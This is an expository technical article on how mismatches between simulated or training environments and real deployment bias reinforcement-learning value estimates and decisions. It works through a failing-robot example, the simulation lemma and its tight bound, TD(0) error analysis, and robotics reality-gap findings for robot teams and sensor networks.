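# Reinforcement learning when training and deployment environments differ: robust and federated methods for distributed control

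## What does it mean for training and deployment environments to differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Roboticists have used it to make four-legged robots cross rough ground, to race drones and to train robot hands. Trials on real machines are slow and costly, so most of the learning happens in a simulator, or on one machine before the controller is used on others. The machine that finally runs the controller differs in friction, gear wear and radio reception, and a controller tuned to other conditions can perform badly on it.

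Two families of methods address the problem. Robust reinforcement learning trains a controller for the worst case within a range of possible environments. In federated reinforcement learning, many machines learn separately and combine what they have learned without exchanging raw data. The case for both looks strongest in robot teams and sensor networks, where no two units work under exactly the same conditions, but its actual strength depends on what differs between the environments and which unit's environment is treated as the right one.

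### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the agent's reward for that step. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

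The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the weights add up to $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead.

The running example is a robot that is either working or failed. At each step, a working robot can drive slowly, which earns a reward of 0.6 and never causes failure, or fast, which earns 1 but causes permanent failure with probability $f$. A failed robot earns 0 on every step. The discount factor is 0.95.

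The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent earns $t$ steps after starting in $s$.

Slow driving is therefore worth $0.6 \times 20 = 12$. For fast driving it is easier to use the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the reward of the present step and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

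$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

A failed robot has value 0, so the value $V$ of driving fast satisfies $V = 1 + 0.95(1-f)V$, which gives

$$V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{1}{1-0.95(1-f)}.$$

| Chance of failure per fast step | Value of always driving fast | Value of always driving slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 12 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 12 |
| 2% | 14.5 | 12 |
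| 3.5% | 12.0 | 12 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 12 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 12 |

Fast driving is the better policy only while $f$ is below about 3.5%, so an error of a few percentage points in one entry of the kernel can lead to choosing the wrong policy.

To choose between actions an agent needs slightly finer information than $V$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ from then on. The Q-function of the best policy, $Q^{\star}$, satisfies its own version of the Bellman equation:

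$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{\star}(s',a').$$

With $f$ at 1%, a fast step is worth 16.8, and a single slow step followed by fast driving is worth 16.6. One slow step therefore lowers the value by only 0.2, although driving slowly forever would lower it by 4.8. Because the gap between the two actions is so small, a modest error in an estimated Q-function can make the agent choose the wrong one, and the agent then repeats it on every step.

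### Learning values from samples

An agent that knew the kernel could simply solve these equations. Usually it does not, and has to estimate the values from experience. The simplest method for judging a fixed policy is temporal-difference learning in its one-step form, TD(0). After each step, from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ with reward $r_t$, the agent corrects its estimate for the state it has just left:

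$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate of the state's value based on this step and the agent's previous estimate.

Suppose the robot's estimate for the working state is 10, it drives fast, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If it survives the step, the new evidence is $1 + 0.95 \times 10 = 10.5$ and the estimate rises to 10.05. If it fails, the evidence is 1 and the estimate drops to 9.1. The small rises and the rare large drops cancel when one fast step in 19 ends in failure, and at that failure rate fast driving is worth exactly 10. (Somebody has to put a working robot back on the track after each failure, or the learning stops.)

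Q-learning applies the same idea to the search for the best policy. It updates the estimate for the state and action just tried, on the assumption that the agent will act as well as it can from the next state on:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right].$$

Chi and colleagues analyse a version that draws a fresh sample for every state and action in each round. This is feasible in a simulator, but a robot in the field can update only the state-action pair it has just tried.

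The kernel appears in neither update and affects them only through the observed next states, which come from whatever environment supplies the data. Under standard conditions (small steps, bounded rewards, every state visited again and again), TD(0) converges to the value function of that environment. If the policy will run in a different environment, more data from the same source will not correct the estimate. In *Collaborative Value Function Estimation Under Model Mismatch*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that includes a term neither more iterations nor smaller steps remove.

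### The reality gap and the performance gap

A mismatch is any difference between the environment that supplies the training data and the one in which the policy runs. The most important difference for the theory is between transition kernels. Robotics researchers consider a longer list of differences, and they also draw a distinction that theoretical work tends to omit.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, separate the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Its main parts are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception, and the dynamics part is

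$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The performance gap belongs to one policy. It is the difference between that policy's expected discounted return $J$ in the two environments:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

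Suppose a fast step fails 1% of the time in the simulator and 5% of the time on the real track. The two kernels then differ by four percentage points on fast steps, and they agree on slow steps. The fast policy scores 16.8 in simulation and 10.3 in reality, a performance gap of about 6.5. The slow policy scores 12 in both, so it has no performance gap. The formula for $G_{\text{dyn}}$ averages over states and actions that occur in the real environment. If the data came from a robot that only drove slowly, the dynamics gap would therefore also be zero, and the simulator's error would go undetected until a robot drove fast.

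Aljalbout and colleagues argue that the performance gap matters more in practice. Nobody can build a perfect simulator, but a policy trained in a bad one can still transfer well if it is insensitive to the simulator's errors. They cite work on model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a model of the dynamics and then plans with it. In that work, models that were accurate mainly in high-reward regions gave better control than models that were equally accurate everywhere. The converse danger is that a policy scores well in simulation because it exploits a modelling error.

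Transfer should aim for a high return in deployment, rather than for the smallest performance gap, as the survey states. A robot that never moves has a performance gap of zero. If the real failure rate in the example were 2% instead of 5%, fast driving would have a gap of 2.3 and slow driving would have none, yet fast driving would still have the higher real return, 14.5 against 12. The gap helps in judging how far to trust the simulator's forecast of the real return, and for that purpose its sign is worth keeping. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the simulated score minus the real one, so a positive number means the simulator overestimated the policy's performance.

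Even a large gap between simulated and real performance can be harmless when choosing between policies. If a simulator overrates every policy by the same amount, the best one still scores highest. The survey describes a measure of how closely simulated scores track real ones, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the two across a set of policies. A value near zero means that an improvement in simulation does little to predict performance on the robot.

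### Four sources of the reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to four places: dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

Errors in dynamics come from wrong physical parameters, simplified contact, coarse time steps and unmodelled effects. Most simulators leave out the battery, for example. A motor's torque scales with the voltage it receives, and that voltage sags under load and as the battery ages. When a policy commands a sudden acceleration, the motor then produces less torque than it did in training, and the limb falls short of the intended motion.

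Perception covers everything between the world and the controller's input. Many simulators add noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading. A real depth camera is less accurate at long range and loses data at the edges of objects, so a policy trained with the simulated noise can fail on the camera's real output.

The actuation gap is the difference between how simulated and real motors turn commands into motion. Simulated motors typically respond immediately and in proportion to the command, whereas real ones lag, have play in their gears, and receive commands through vendor firmware whose filters the user often cannot inspect. As a result, the robot moves jerkily or late at high speed.

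System design is the miscellaneous category, and perhaps the most important one for distributed control. It includes communication, safety mechanisms, control frequencies and task setup. For example, many real robots slow to a safe stop when they lose too many data packets in a row. Simulators almost never include this behaviour, so the robot may freeze or brake in a way that never occurred in training.

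Other authors classify these mismatches differently. Liu and colleagues, who want to apply the vocabulary of robotics to software agents built on language models, sort them by the part of the decision process affected: observation, action, transition or reward. *Physical AI* (2026) also treats the objective as a separate category. Its example is a simulated insertion task that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. More accurate physics would not fix this. Classifying the gaps matters because each kind needs its own remedy. To diagnose a gap in dynamics, *Physical AI* suggests replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses.

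Much of this list fits into the transition kernel. A weak motor and a lost packet both change the probabilities of the next state given the command. Delay is harder to fit because the next state then also depends on older commands. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) describes the standard fix, which is to include the last few actions in the state. The number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the delay. Perception errors fit least well because they change what the controller knows about the world, not how the world behaves. Results about kernels therefore apply to much of the reality gap, but not all of it.

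### Distributed control and its many mismatches

In centralised control, one unit observes the whole system and decides for every part of it. Martínez, Cortés and Bullo (2007), in *Motion Coordination with Distributed Information*, call an algorithm distributed when it uses local rather than global information. Each agent computes its action from its own state and those of its neighbours, and a graph specifies which agents are neighbours, for instance all those within a given distance. Distributed control is useful because, as *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes, a central controller's sensing and computing requirements become infeasible as agents are added, and the whole system stops if that controller fails. *Data-driven control of network systems* (2025) gives robot formations, estimation over sensor networks and power management in electrical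 grids as typical applications.

A robot trained in a simulator faces a mismatch with several components, and in a team this mismatch differs from unit to unit, even when all the units came from the same factory. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on two Franka Research 3 robot arms. They recorded one movement of 180 time steps on the first arm and replayed the same commands 50 times. The first arm strayed from the recorded path by 6.3 mm and the second by 32.6 mm. They attributed the difference to wear, manufacturing variation and small differences in set-up, such as cable tension.

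They then trained a policy on demonstrations from the first arm to lift a box onto a desk. It succeeded in 98% of trials on that arm and in 18% on the other. The policy learned by imitation rather than from rewards, but the same kind of mismatch can affect reinforcement learning. The mismatch lay largely in how each arm turned commands into motion. A policy that instead predicted the desired displacement, with a small model fitted to each arm to turn displacements into commands, succeeded in 84% of trials on the second arm. The experiment covered only one task and two arms, so it doesn't show how common such a large drop is. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, ran its evaluation on two robots that had contributed no training data, because units of the same model vary in hardware, calibration and execution.

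Wheeled and legged robots also encounter patches of changing friction and loose debris, which simulators either ignore or replace with simple random noise. Two identical robots on different parts of a site therefore have different kernels, and each robot's kernel changes as it moves.

Radio links are another source of difference, though a single robot with an on-board computer can do without them. Purves and Liò tested their effect with CartPole, a standard task in which the controller keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and earns one point per step, up to 500. The simulated cart ran on a small Raspberry Pi computer and the policy on a desktop machine, so the physics stayed the same and only the connection changed. A policy trained without delays scored 495 when both parts ran on one machine. Over a degraded Wi-Fi link, with an average delay of 80 milliseconds and a tenth of the packets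 lost, it scored 92. The radio may not account for the whole drop, because the same policy scored only 288 over an Ethernet cable with a 2-millisecond delay and no losses. Splitting the system across two machines seems to have lowered the score by itself. These delays occur inside the control loop, between sensing and acting, and are separate from the traffic by which federated agents exchange what they have learned.

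In *A lightweight Outlier Detection for Characterizing Radio- and Environment-Specific Link Quality Fluctuation*, Kidane and Dargie (2026) placed small sensor-network nodes at 15 outdoor sites in Germany, on rivers and lakes, in forests and gardens, and under bridges. They recorded received signal strength for four types of radio. Differences between sites explained between 9% and 30% of the variance in signal strength, depending on the radio, while differences between individual nodes explained between 2% and 18%. The site mattered more than the node for every type of radio, though for one the gap was small (21% against 18%). Calibrating every node in the laboratory would therefore leave the larger of these two sources of variation in place.

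### Whose environment is the right one?

Papers on mismatch often share a vocabulary while they solve different problems. Three situations need separating, and the running example shows why.

The classic case has one simulator and one deployment environment. For example, the failure rate might be 1% in the simulator and 5% in deployment. Success means a high return in the deployment environment, so any difference between the two is an error in the simulator.

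In a second group of papers, many agents each have data from a differently perturbed environment, and the goal is to learn the value function of a single common environment. Beikmohammadi and colleagues model each agent's kernel as a distorted copy of the true one, and the agents pool their estimates to recover the true values. Suppose two robots fail on 1% and 5% of fast steps, while the failure rate in the common environment is 3%. Each robot's own experience is then misleading, but pooling can help if the distortions scatter around the common kernel instead of all being in the same direction. Several imperfect simulators of one power plant would fit this description well.

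The third situation has the same two robots and the same two failure rates, but now each robot has to work in its own environment. The failure rates are no longer distorted, so the robot that fails on 5% of fast steps should drive slowly, while the other should drive fast. A shared estimate of 3% would make both drive fast.

These problems are easy to confuse. Beikmohammadi and colleagues motivate their analysis with robot teams whose members differ in actuators, sensors and physical limits, and with sensor networks in fluctuating surroundings. But a robot with a worn actuator will keep working with that actuator, so its true environment is the one that includes the wear, and the common environment describes a different machine. The problem their theorems address is well posed, but it will often not be the one a robot team needs to solve.

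Papers that let every agent keep its own environment still differ in their goals. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) gives each agent a policy fitted to its own kernel and shares only part of what the agents learn. *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity* (2026) instead looks for one policy that performs well across all the agents' environments. Such a policy may not exist. *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning with Markov Noise in Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) gives the example of cars with different configurations and surroundings, where one cannot know in advance whether the pooled data will yield a controller that suits them all. For the two robots, the answer depends on their failure rates. If they fail on 1% and 2% of fast steps, driving fast is best for both and they lose nothing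 by sharing a policy. If they fail on 1% and 5%, any single choice of speed is wrong for one of them.

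## How does a mismatch bias a learned value function?

The simplest case has one simulator, one deployment environment and one fixed policy. Suppose the robot always drives fast, and a fast step never causes failure in the simulator but causes it 5% of the time on the real track. If the robot estimates the value of fast driving by TD(0) from simulated steps only, its estimate will settle at 20, whereas the true value on the real track is 10.26.

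### Why more data does not remove the bias

TD(0) adjusts its estimate $V$ until it equals, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In simulation, a fast step gives a reward of 1 and always leaves the robot working, so this target is $1 + 0.95V$, which equals $V$ only when $V$ is 20. More simulated steps would only bring the estimate closer to 20.

The same thing happens with many states. For a fixed policy, let $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$ be the matrices of transition probabilities between states, and $V_{\text{real}}$ the vector of true values. Beikmohammadi and colleagues follow the error $e_t = V_t - V_{\text{real}}$ from one update to the next:

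$$e_{t+1} = \left[(1-\alpha)I + \alpha\gamma P_{\text{sim}}\right]e_t + \alpha\gamma\,(P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}})V_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,\xi_t.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\xi_t$ is the noise that comes from seeing one next state instead of the average over all of them. The matrix in brackets shrinks the old error a little at every step. The term with $P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}}$ pushes the estimate by the same amount at every step, and the error settles where the push and the shrinkage balance. A smaller step size weakens both equally, so the balance point stays where it is and only the noise gets smaller. (Strictly, the equation describes a version that updates every state at each step. TD(0) updates only the state it has just left, which makes it slower, but it has the same balance point as long as the agent keeps visiting every state.)

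Adding some real data shifts the estimate but doesn't remove the bias. If half of the robot's fast steps come from the simulator and half from the track, the failure rate in the combined data is 2.5%, and the estimate settles at 13.6. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, studied this kind of mixing on Humanoid, a standard task with a simulated walking figure. Their "real" environment was also a simulation, and their "simulator" was a copy of it with the strength and direction of gravity changed. Giving the simulated data a weight of 0.8 reduced the error in the estimated Q-values when real data were scarce. As real data accumulated, the error levelled off above that of an estimate from real data alone. With a weight of 0.2, the result stayed close to the real-only estimate throughout. Simulated data therefore reduce noise but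 add bias, so they help only while noise is the larger problem.

Hemo and colleagues also found a way to use simulated data without adding its bias. For each state and action in the real data, they reset the simulator to that state, try the same action, and compute the simulated learning signal. They subtract this signal from the real one and add back its average, which they estimate from plentiful simulated data reweighted to match the states visited in reality. The two adjustments cancel on average, so the simulator's errors don't bias the result. Where the real and simulated signals rise and fall together, the subtraction also removes some of the noise. On Humanoid, this method beat the real-only estimate at every amount of real data, and beat plain mixing above about 2,000 real samples. It cannot reduce the noise that comes from chance in the real next state. The fast robot would therefore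 gain little, because nearly all of its noise comes from whether a particular step ends in failure.

### The exact error

Each value function satisfies its own Bellman equation, $V_{\text{sim}} = r + \gamma P_{\text{sim}}V_{\text{sim}}$ in the simulator and $V_{\text{real}} = r + \gamma P_{\text{real}}V_{\text{real}}$ in reality. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma P_{\text{real}}V_{\text{sim}}$ on the right, gives

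$$V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}} = \gamma\,(P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}})V_{\text{sim}} + \gamma P_{\text{real}}\,(V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}).$$

Solving for the difference yields the exact error:

$$V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}} = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P_{\text{real}})^{-1}(P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}})\,V_{\text{sim}}.$$

The product $(P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}})V_{\text{sim}}$ is the one-step error, the amount by which the simulator overvalues the agent's next state. For the robot, the simulator shifts 5% of the probability from the failed state, worth 0, to the working state, worth 20 in the simulator, so the one-step error is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_{\text{real}} + \gamma^2 P_{\text{real}}^2 + \cdots$, so it adds up the one-step errors over the future, weighting each state by the discounted time the real robot spends there.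 The real robot spends 10.26 discounted steps in the working state, so the total error is $0.95 \times 10.26 \times 1 = 9.74$.

Simulator errors therefore don't bias a policy's estimated value if they occur in states the policy never visits, or if they replace one state with another of equal value. For example, a simulator that often puts the robot in the wrong lane still gives the right value if both lanes are equally good. This is one reason why, as *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) points out, the simulator settings that predict the world most accurately generally don't produce the policies that perform best in the real world.

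Training a model only to predict rewards, without regard to whether its states are right, can favour a worse model, however much data there is. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a small example. From the start, the true environment moves to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives 0 in A and 1 in C. A wrong model always moves to a state B, where both actions give 0.5. When both models predict the rewards of random action sequences, the wrong model has an expected squared error of 1/4 and the true model has 1/2, because the true model often samples A when the data came from C. Yet under the wrong model the best policy (left in A, right in C) has a value of 0.5, while its true value is 1.

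### The simulation lemma and its tight form

The exact formula requires both kernels, and anyone who knew the real one would have no need of the simulator. In practice one might know only a limit on how far apart they are. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh turned such a limit into a limit on the value error in 2002, in a result known as the simulation lemma. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the simulated reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and that the absolute differences between simulated and real next-state probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon_T$ in every state. In its modern form the lemma is

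$$\left|V_{\text{sim}}(s) - V_{\text{real}}(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For the robot, $\epsilon_R$ is 0 and $\epsilon_T$ is 0.1, because the simulator assigns 0.05 too much probability to the working state and 0.05 too little to the failed one. The bound is therefore 19. No value error in this example can exceed 20, so the bound rules out only errors between 19 and 20.

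Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the slack to the usual proof. That proof bounds the error at one step by a new one-step error plus $\gamma$ times the error at the next step, which adds another $\epsilon_T/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, or 5% for the robot. The total reaches 100% after 20 steps and 200% after 40, which is impossible because a real robot that has already failed cannot fail again.

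Their own proof follows the probability on which the two environments still agree. Two next-state distributions that differ by $\epsilon_T$ in total have an overlap of at least $1 - \epsilon_T/2$. At every step, at least this fraction of the existing overlap survives, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)^t.$$

For the robot this is 36% after 20 steps and 13% after 40. Where the two environments agree, they can differ only in the reward, by $\epsilon_R$. Where they disagree, the difference is at most a full reward of 1. Adding up over all steps with the discount gives

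$$\left|V_{\text{sim}}(s) - V_{\text{real}}(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

With the robot's numbers, the bound is $20 - 10.26 = 9.74$, exactly the actual error. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound can hold in general by constructing a pair of environments where the error equals the bound. When the rewards are correct, their pair is the running example, in which one state gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and there is a small chance of moving permanently from the first to the second. They also explain that a chance of failure does so much damage because it acts like a lower discount factor. A robot that fails on 5% of its steps values the future as if its discount factor were $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$.

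For small mismatches, the older lemma is nearly as good. If the real failure rate were 0.1%, the older lemma would give 0.38 and the tight bound 0.37. Lobel and Parr show that the older bound is the best linear approximation to theirs near zero mismatch. This helps to explain why it is still used, for instance in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026). *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that the dependence on horizon and error in such bounds is already tight, and concludes that improvement must come from the simulator's training objective. The premise holds only for small mismatches, but the conclusion is still reasonable because the exact formula shows that some simulator errors affect the value more than others.

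### Discounting and the dispute over compounding errors

The discount factor, which sets how far ahead the robot plans, strongly affects this bias. In the table, only the discount factor varies, while the failure rate stays at 0% in the simulator and 5% in reality.

| Discount factor | Simulated value | Real value | Actual error (equals the tight bound) | Error as a share of the simulated value | Older bound |
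|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 17% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 31% | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 49% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 83% | 495 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 980 | 98% | 49,950 |

A real robot that always drives fast lasts 20 steps on average, so driving fast is never worth more than 20, whatever the discount factor. The simulated robot never fails, so its value grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Lowering the discount factor would make the estimate more accurate but also change the task. At a discount factor of 0.8, driving slowly is worth only 3, so even a robot with a perfect model of the track would drive fast and break down sooner.

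Researchers who plan with learned models often complain that errors compound, because each prediction starts from a slightly wrong predicted state and the simulated path drifts away from the real one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the simulation lemma as showing this effect. Because the older bound has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator, they conclude that the value error grows with the square of the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and they give this as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. Jiang calls the growth in essentially the same formula linear and says that one cannot hope for better in general.

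Much of this disagreement is about units. The older bound is quadratic in the horizon when measured in reward, but linear when measured as a share of the largest possible value, because that value also grows in proportion to the horizon. In the table, the actual share grows more slowly still because it can never exceed 100%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the same ceiling to a task of fixed length, where the probability misplaced after $H$ steps is at most $H$ times the one-step error and never more than 1.

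Jiang attributes the poor results in practice to training models on the wrong one-step error. The theory requires the predicted probabilities of next states to be close to the real ones. Many models instead predict a single next state, and training minimises the squared distance between that prediction and the observed state. A model can achieve a low average distance and still predict states that cannot exist. Jiang cites 2017 work by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw images produced pictures that the real system could never have generated, and the errors then accumulated badly. If Jiang is right, shortening the simulated paths limits this accumulation but does not correct its cause. Luo and colleagues describe another remedy, models that predict several steps at once, but they note that such predictions are harder to learn.

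The probability-based bounds also suit physical machines poorly because they ignore the distance between states. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the simulator places a robot arm one millimetre away from its true position. That error usually matters little, but the two next-state distributions have no overlap, so $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2. With $\gamma = 0.95$, even the tight bound then allows a value error of 19 out of a possible 20. Jiang's condition is smoothness, meaning that nearby states have similar values, so a small error in position causes only a small error in value. Linear control problems with quadratic costs satisfy this condition, and the squared-distance loss works well for them in theory and in practice.

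Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a bound of this type for deterministic dynamics. It depends on how strongly the dynamics, the reward and the policy react to small changes in the state. Let $L_f$ be the largest factor by which the dynamics can magnify a small difference in state or action, and $L_\pi$ the corresponding factor for the policy. The bound requires

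$$\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1.$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ must stay below about 1.05, so small differences may grow by at most about 5% per time step. A robot foot violates any such limit when a tiny difference in its position determines whether it catches the edge of a stair. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the limit is exceeded.

They also measured how much their bound overstates the error. It held in all 525 test cases and was almost exact in some, but in the median case it was about 29 times the actual error for a set of linear control problems and about 286 times for a set of synthetic ones. A bound of this kind shows which properties of a system make errors grow, but it predicts the error for a given machine poorly.

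### How TD(0) approaches the wrong value

The simulation lemma compares the two final value functions. Beikmohammadi and colleagues study how far a single agent's TD(0) estimate is from the true values after $t$ updates. They assume that the matrix of the training environment differs from the true one by at most $\Delta$ in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They consider two kinds of sampling. In independent sampling, the agent draws each starting state independently from the long-run distribution of states and observes one transition. In Markovian sampling, it follows a single path, as a real robot does, so each state depends on the one before.

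Under independent sampling, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|e_t\|_2 \le \underbrace{[1-\alpha(1-\gamma)]^t\,\|e_0\|_2}_{\text{starting error}} + \underbrace{\frac{\gamma\Delta\sqrt{|S|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{\frac{\alpha\sqrt{t}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{32\left(\log\tfrac{t}{\delta}+\tfrac14\right)}}_{\text{sampling noise}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\|e_t\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared errors over all states. The starting error is whatever was wrong with the initial guess, and it fades exponentially. The limit on the noise grows with the number of updates if the step size is fixed, so the agent should use smaller steps for a longer run. With $\alpha = T^{-\eta}$ for a planned run of $T$ updates and an $\eta$ between 1/2 and 1, both the starting error and the noise vanish as $T$ grows. The mismatch term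 contains neither $\alpha$ nor $t$, and stays.

Under Markovian sampling the starting error and the mismatch term are the same, and the noise term becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,(2\tau_\alpha + 1).$$

Here $\tau_\alpha$, which Beikmohammadi and colleagues call a mixing time, is the number of updates after which the noise in each update stays below $\alpha$. This definition is questionable because the next state is random, so the noise normally continues for as long as the agent learns. The proofs also assume that the spectral norm of a transition matrix is at most 1, which is not always true. For the robot that fails on 5% of its fast steps, the norm is about 1.01. The stated rates are therefore less secure than the main conclusion that a mismatch leaves a permanent error, which the exact formula already shows.

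The size of the mismatch term comes from a chain of worst cases. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest value that any state can have, the other comes from adding up the push over all later steps, and $\sqrt{|S|}$ appears because the proof gives every state the largest value at once. In their own experiments Beikmohammadi and colleagues use a random environment with 10 states, a discount factor of 0.8, and a $\Delta$ of 0.1 or 1. For $\Delta = 0.1$ the term is

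$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{10}}{0.2^2} \approx 6.3,$$

or 2.0 per state as a root mean square. No state in this environment can be worth more than 5. For $\Delta = 1$ the bound is 20 per state, four times the largest error that is possible at all.

A rough calculation from the exact formula shows how much smaller the real error must be. The rewards in this environment are random numbers between 0 and 1, and from any state the agent can reach all the others, so the values of the states cluster around 2.5 with a spread of about 0.3. Moving probability between states can only change the estimate through these differences in value, whereas the proof works with the full size of the values. Replacing the maximum value of 5 by the spread of 0.3 gives an error of at most about 0.12 per state for $\Delta = 0.1$, some 17 times below the bound. The theorem is thus good evidence that a permanent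 error exists, and says little about how large it is. (Its federated version, in which averaging across agents reduces part of the mismatch term, raises separate questions.)

### From a wrong value to a wrong decision

An error in value does harm only if it changes what the robot does. In the simulator, fast driving is worth 20 and slow driving 12, so the robot drives fast. On the real track it earns 10.26, whereas driving slowly would have earned 12. The value error is 9.74, but the loss from the wrong decision is 1.74. If the real failure rate were 3%, the value error would still be 7.3, but the robot would lose nothing because fast driving would still earn more than slow driving.

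Adding up the losses from single decisions gives the same total. For a robot that otherwise drives slowly, one fast step on the real track lowers the value from 12 to 11.83, a loss of 0.17. A robot that always drives fast makes this mistake for 10.26 discounted steps, so it loses $0.17 \times 10.26 \approx 1.74$.

To bound the loss in general, let $\pi^{\star}$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat\pi$ the best one in the simulator. Adding and subtracting their simulated values splits the loss into

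$$V^{\pi^{\star}}_{\text{real}} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{\left(V^{\pi^{\star}}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi^{\star}}_{\text{sim}}\right)}_{\text{best policy underrated}} - \underbrace{\left(V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{sim}} - V^{\pi^{\star}}_{\text{sim}}\right)}_{\text{lead in the simulator}} + \underbrace{\left(V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{sim}} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{real}}\right)}_{\text{chosen policy overrated}}.$$

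Because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the simulator, its lead there cannot be negative. The loss is therefore at most the sum of two value errors, and Lobel and Parr bound it by twice the limit for a single policy. The factor of two covers the case where the simulator's value is too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. If the value were 3 too low for slow driving and 3 too high for fast driving, fast driving could look better in the simulator even if slow driving were really better by almost 6.

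For the robot, the general bound is about 19.5, eleven times the actual loss. The simulator values slow driving, the best policy, correctly, but it overrates fast driving by 9.74. Fast driving led by 8 in the simulator, so the loss is $0 - 8 + 9.74 = 1.74$. A large simulated lead is reassuring because the simulator's errors cause a loss only if they exceed it.

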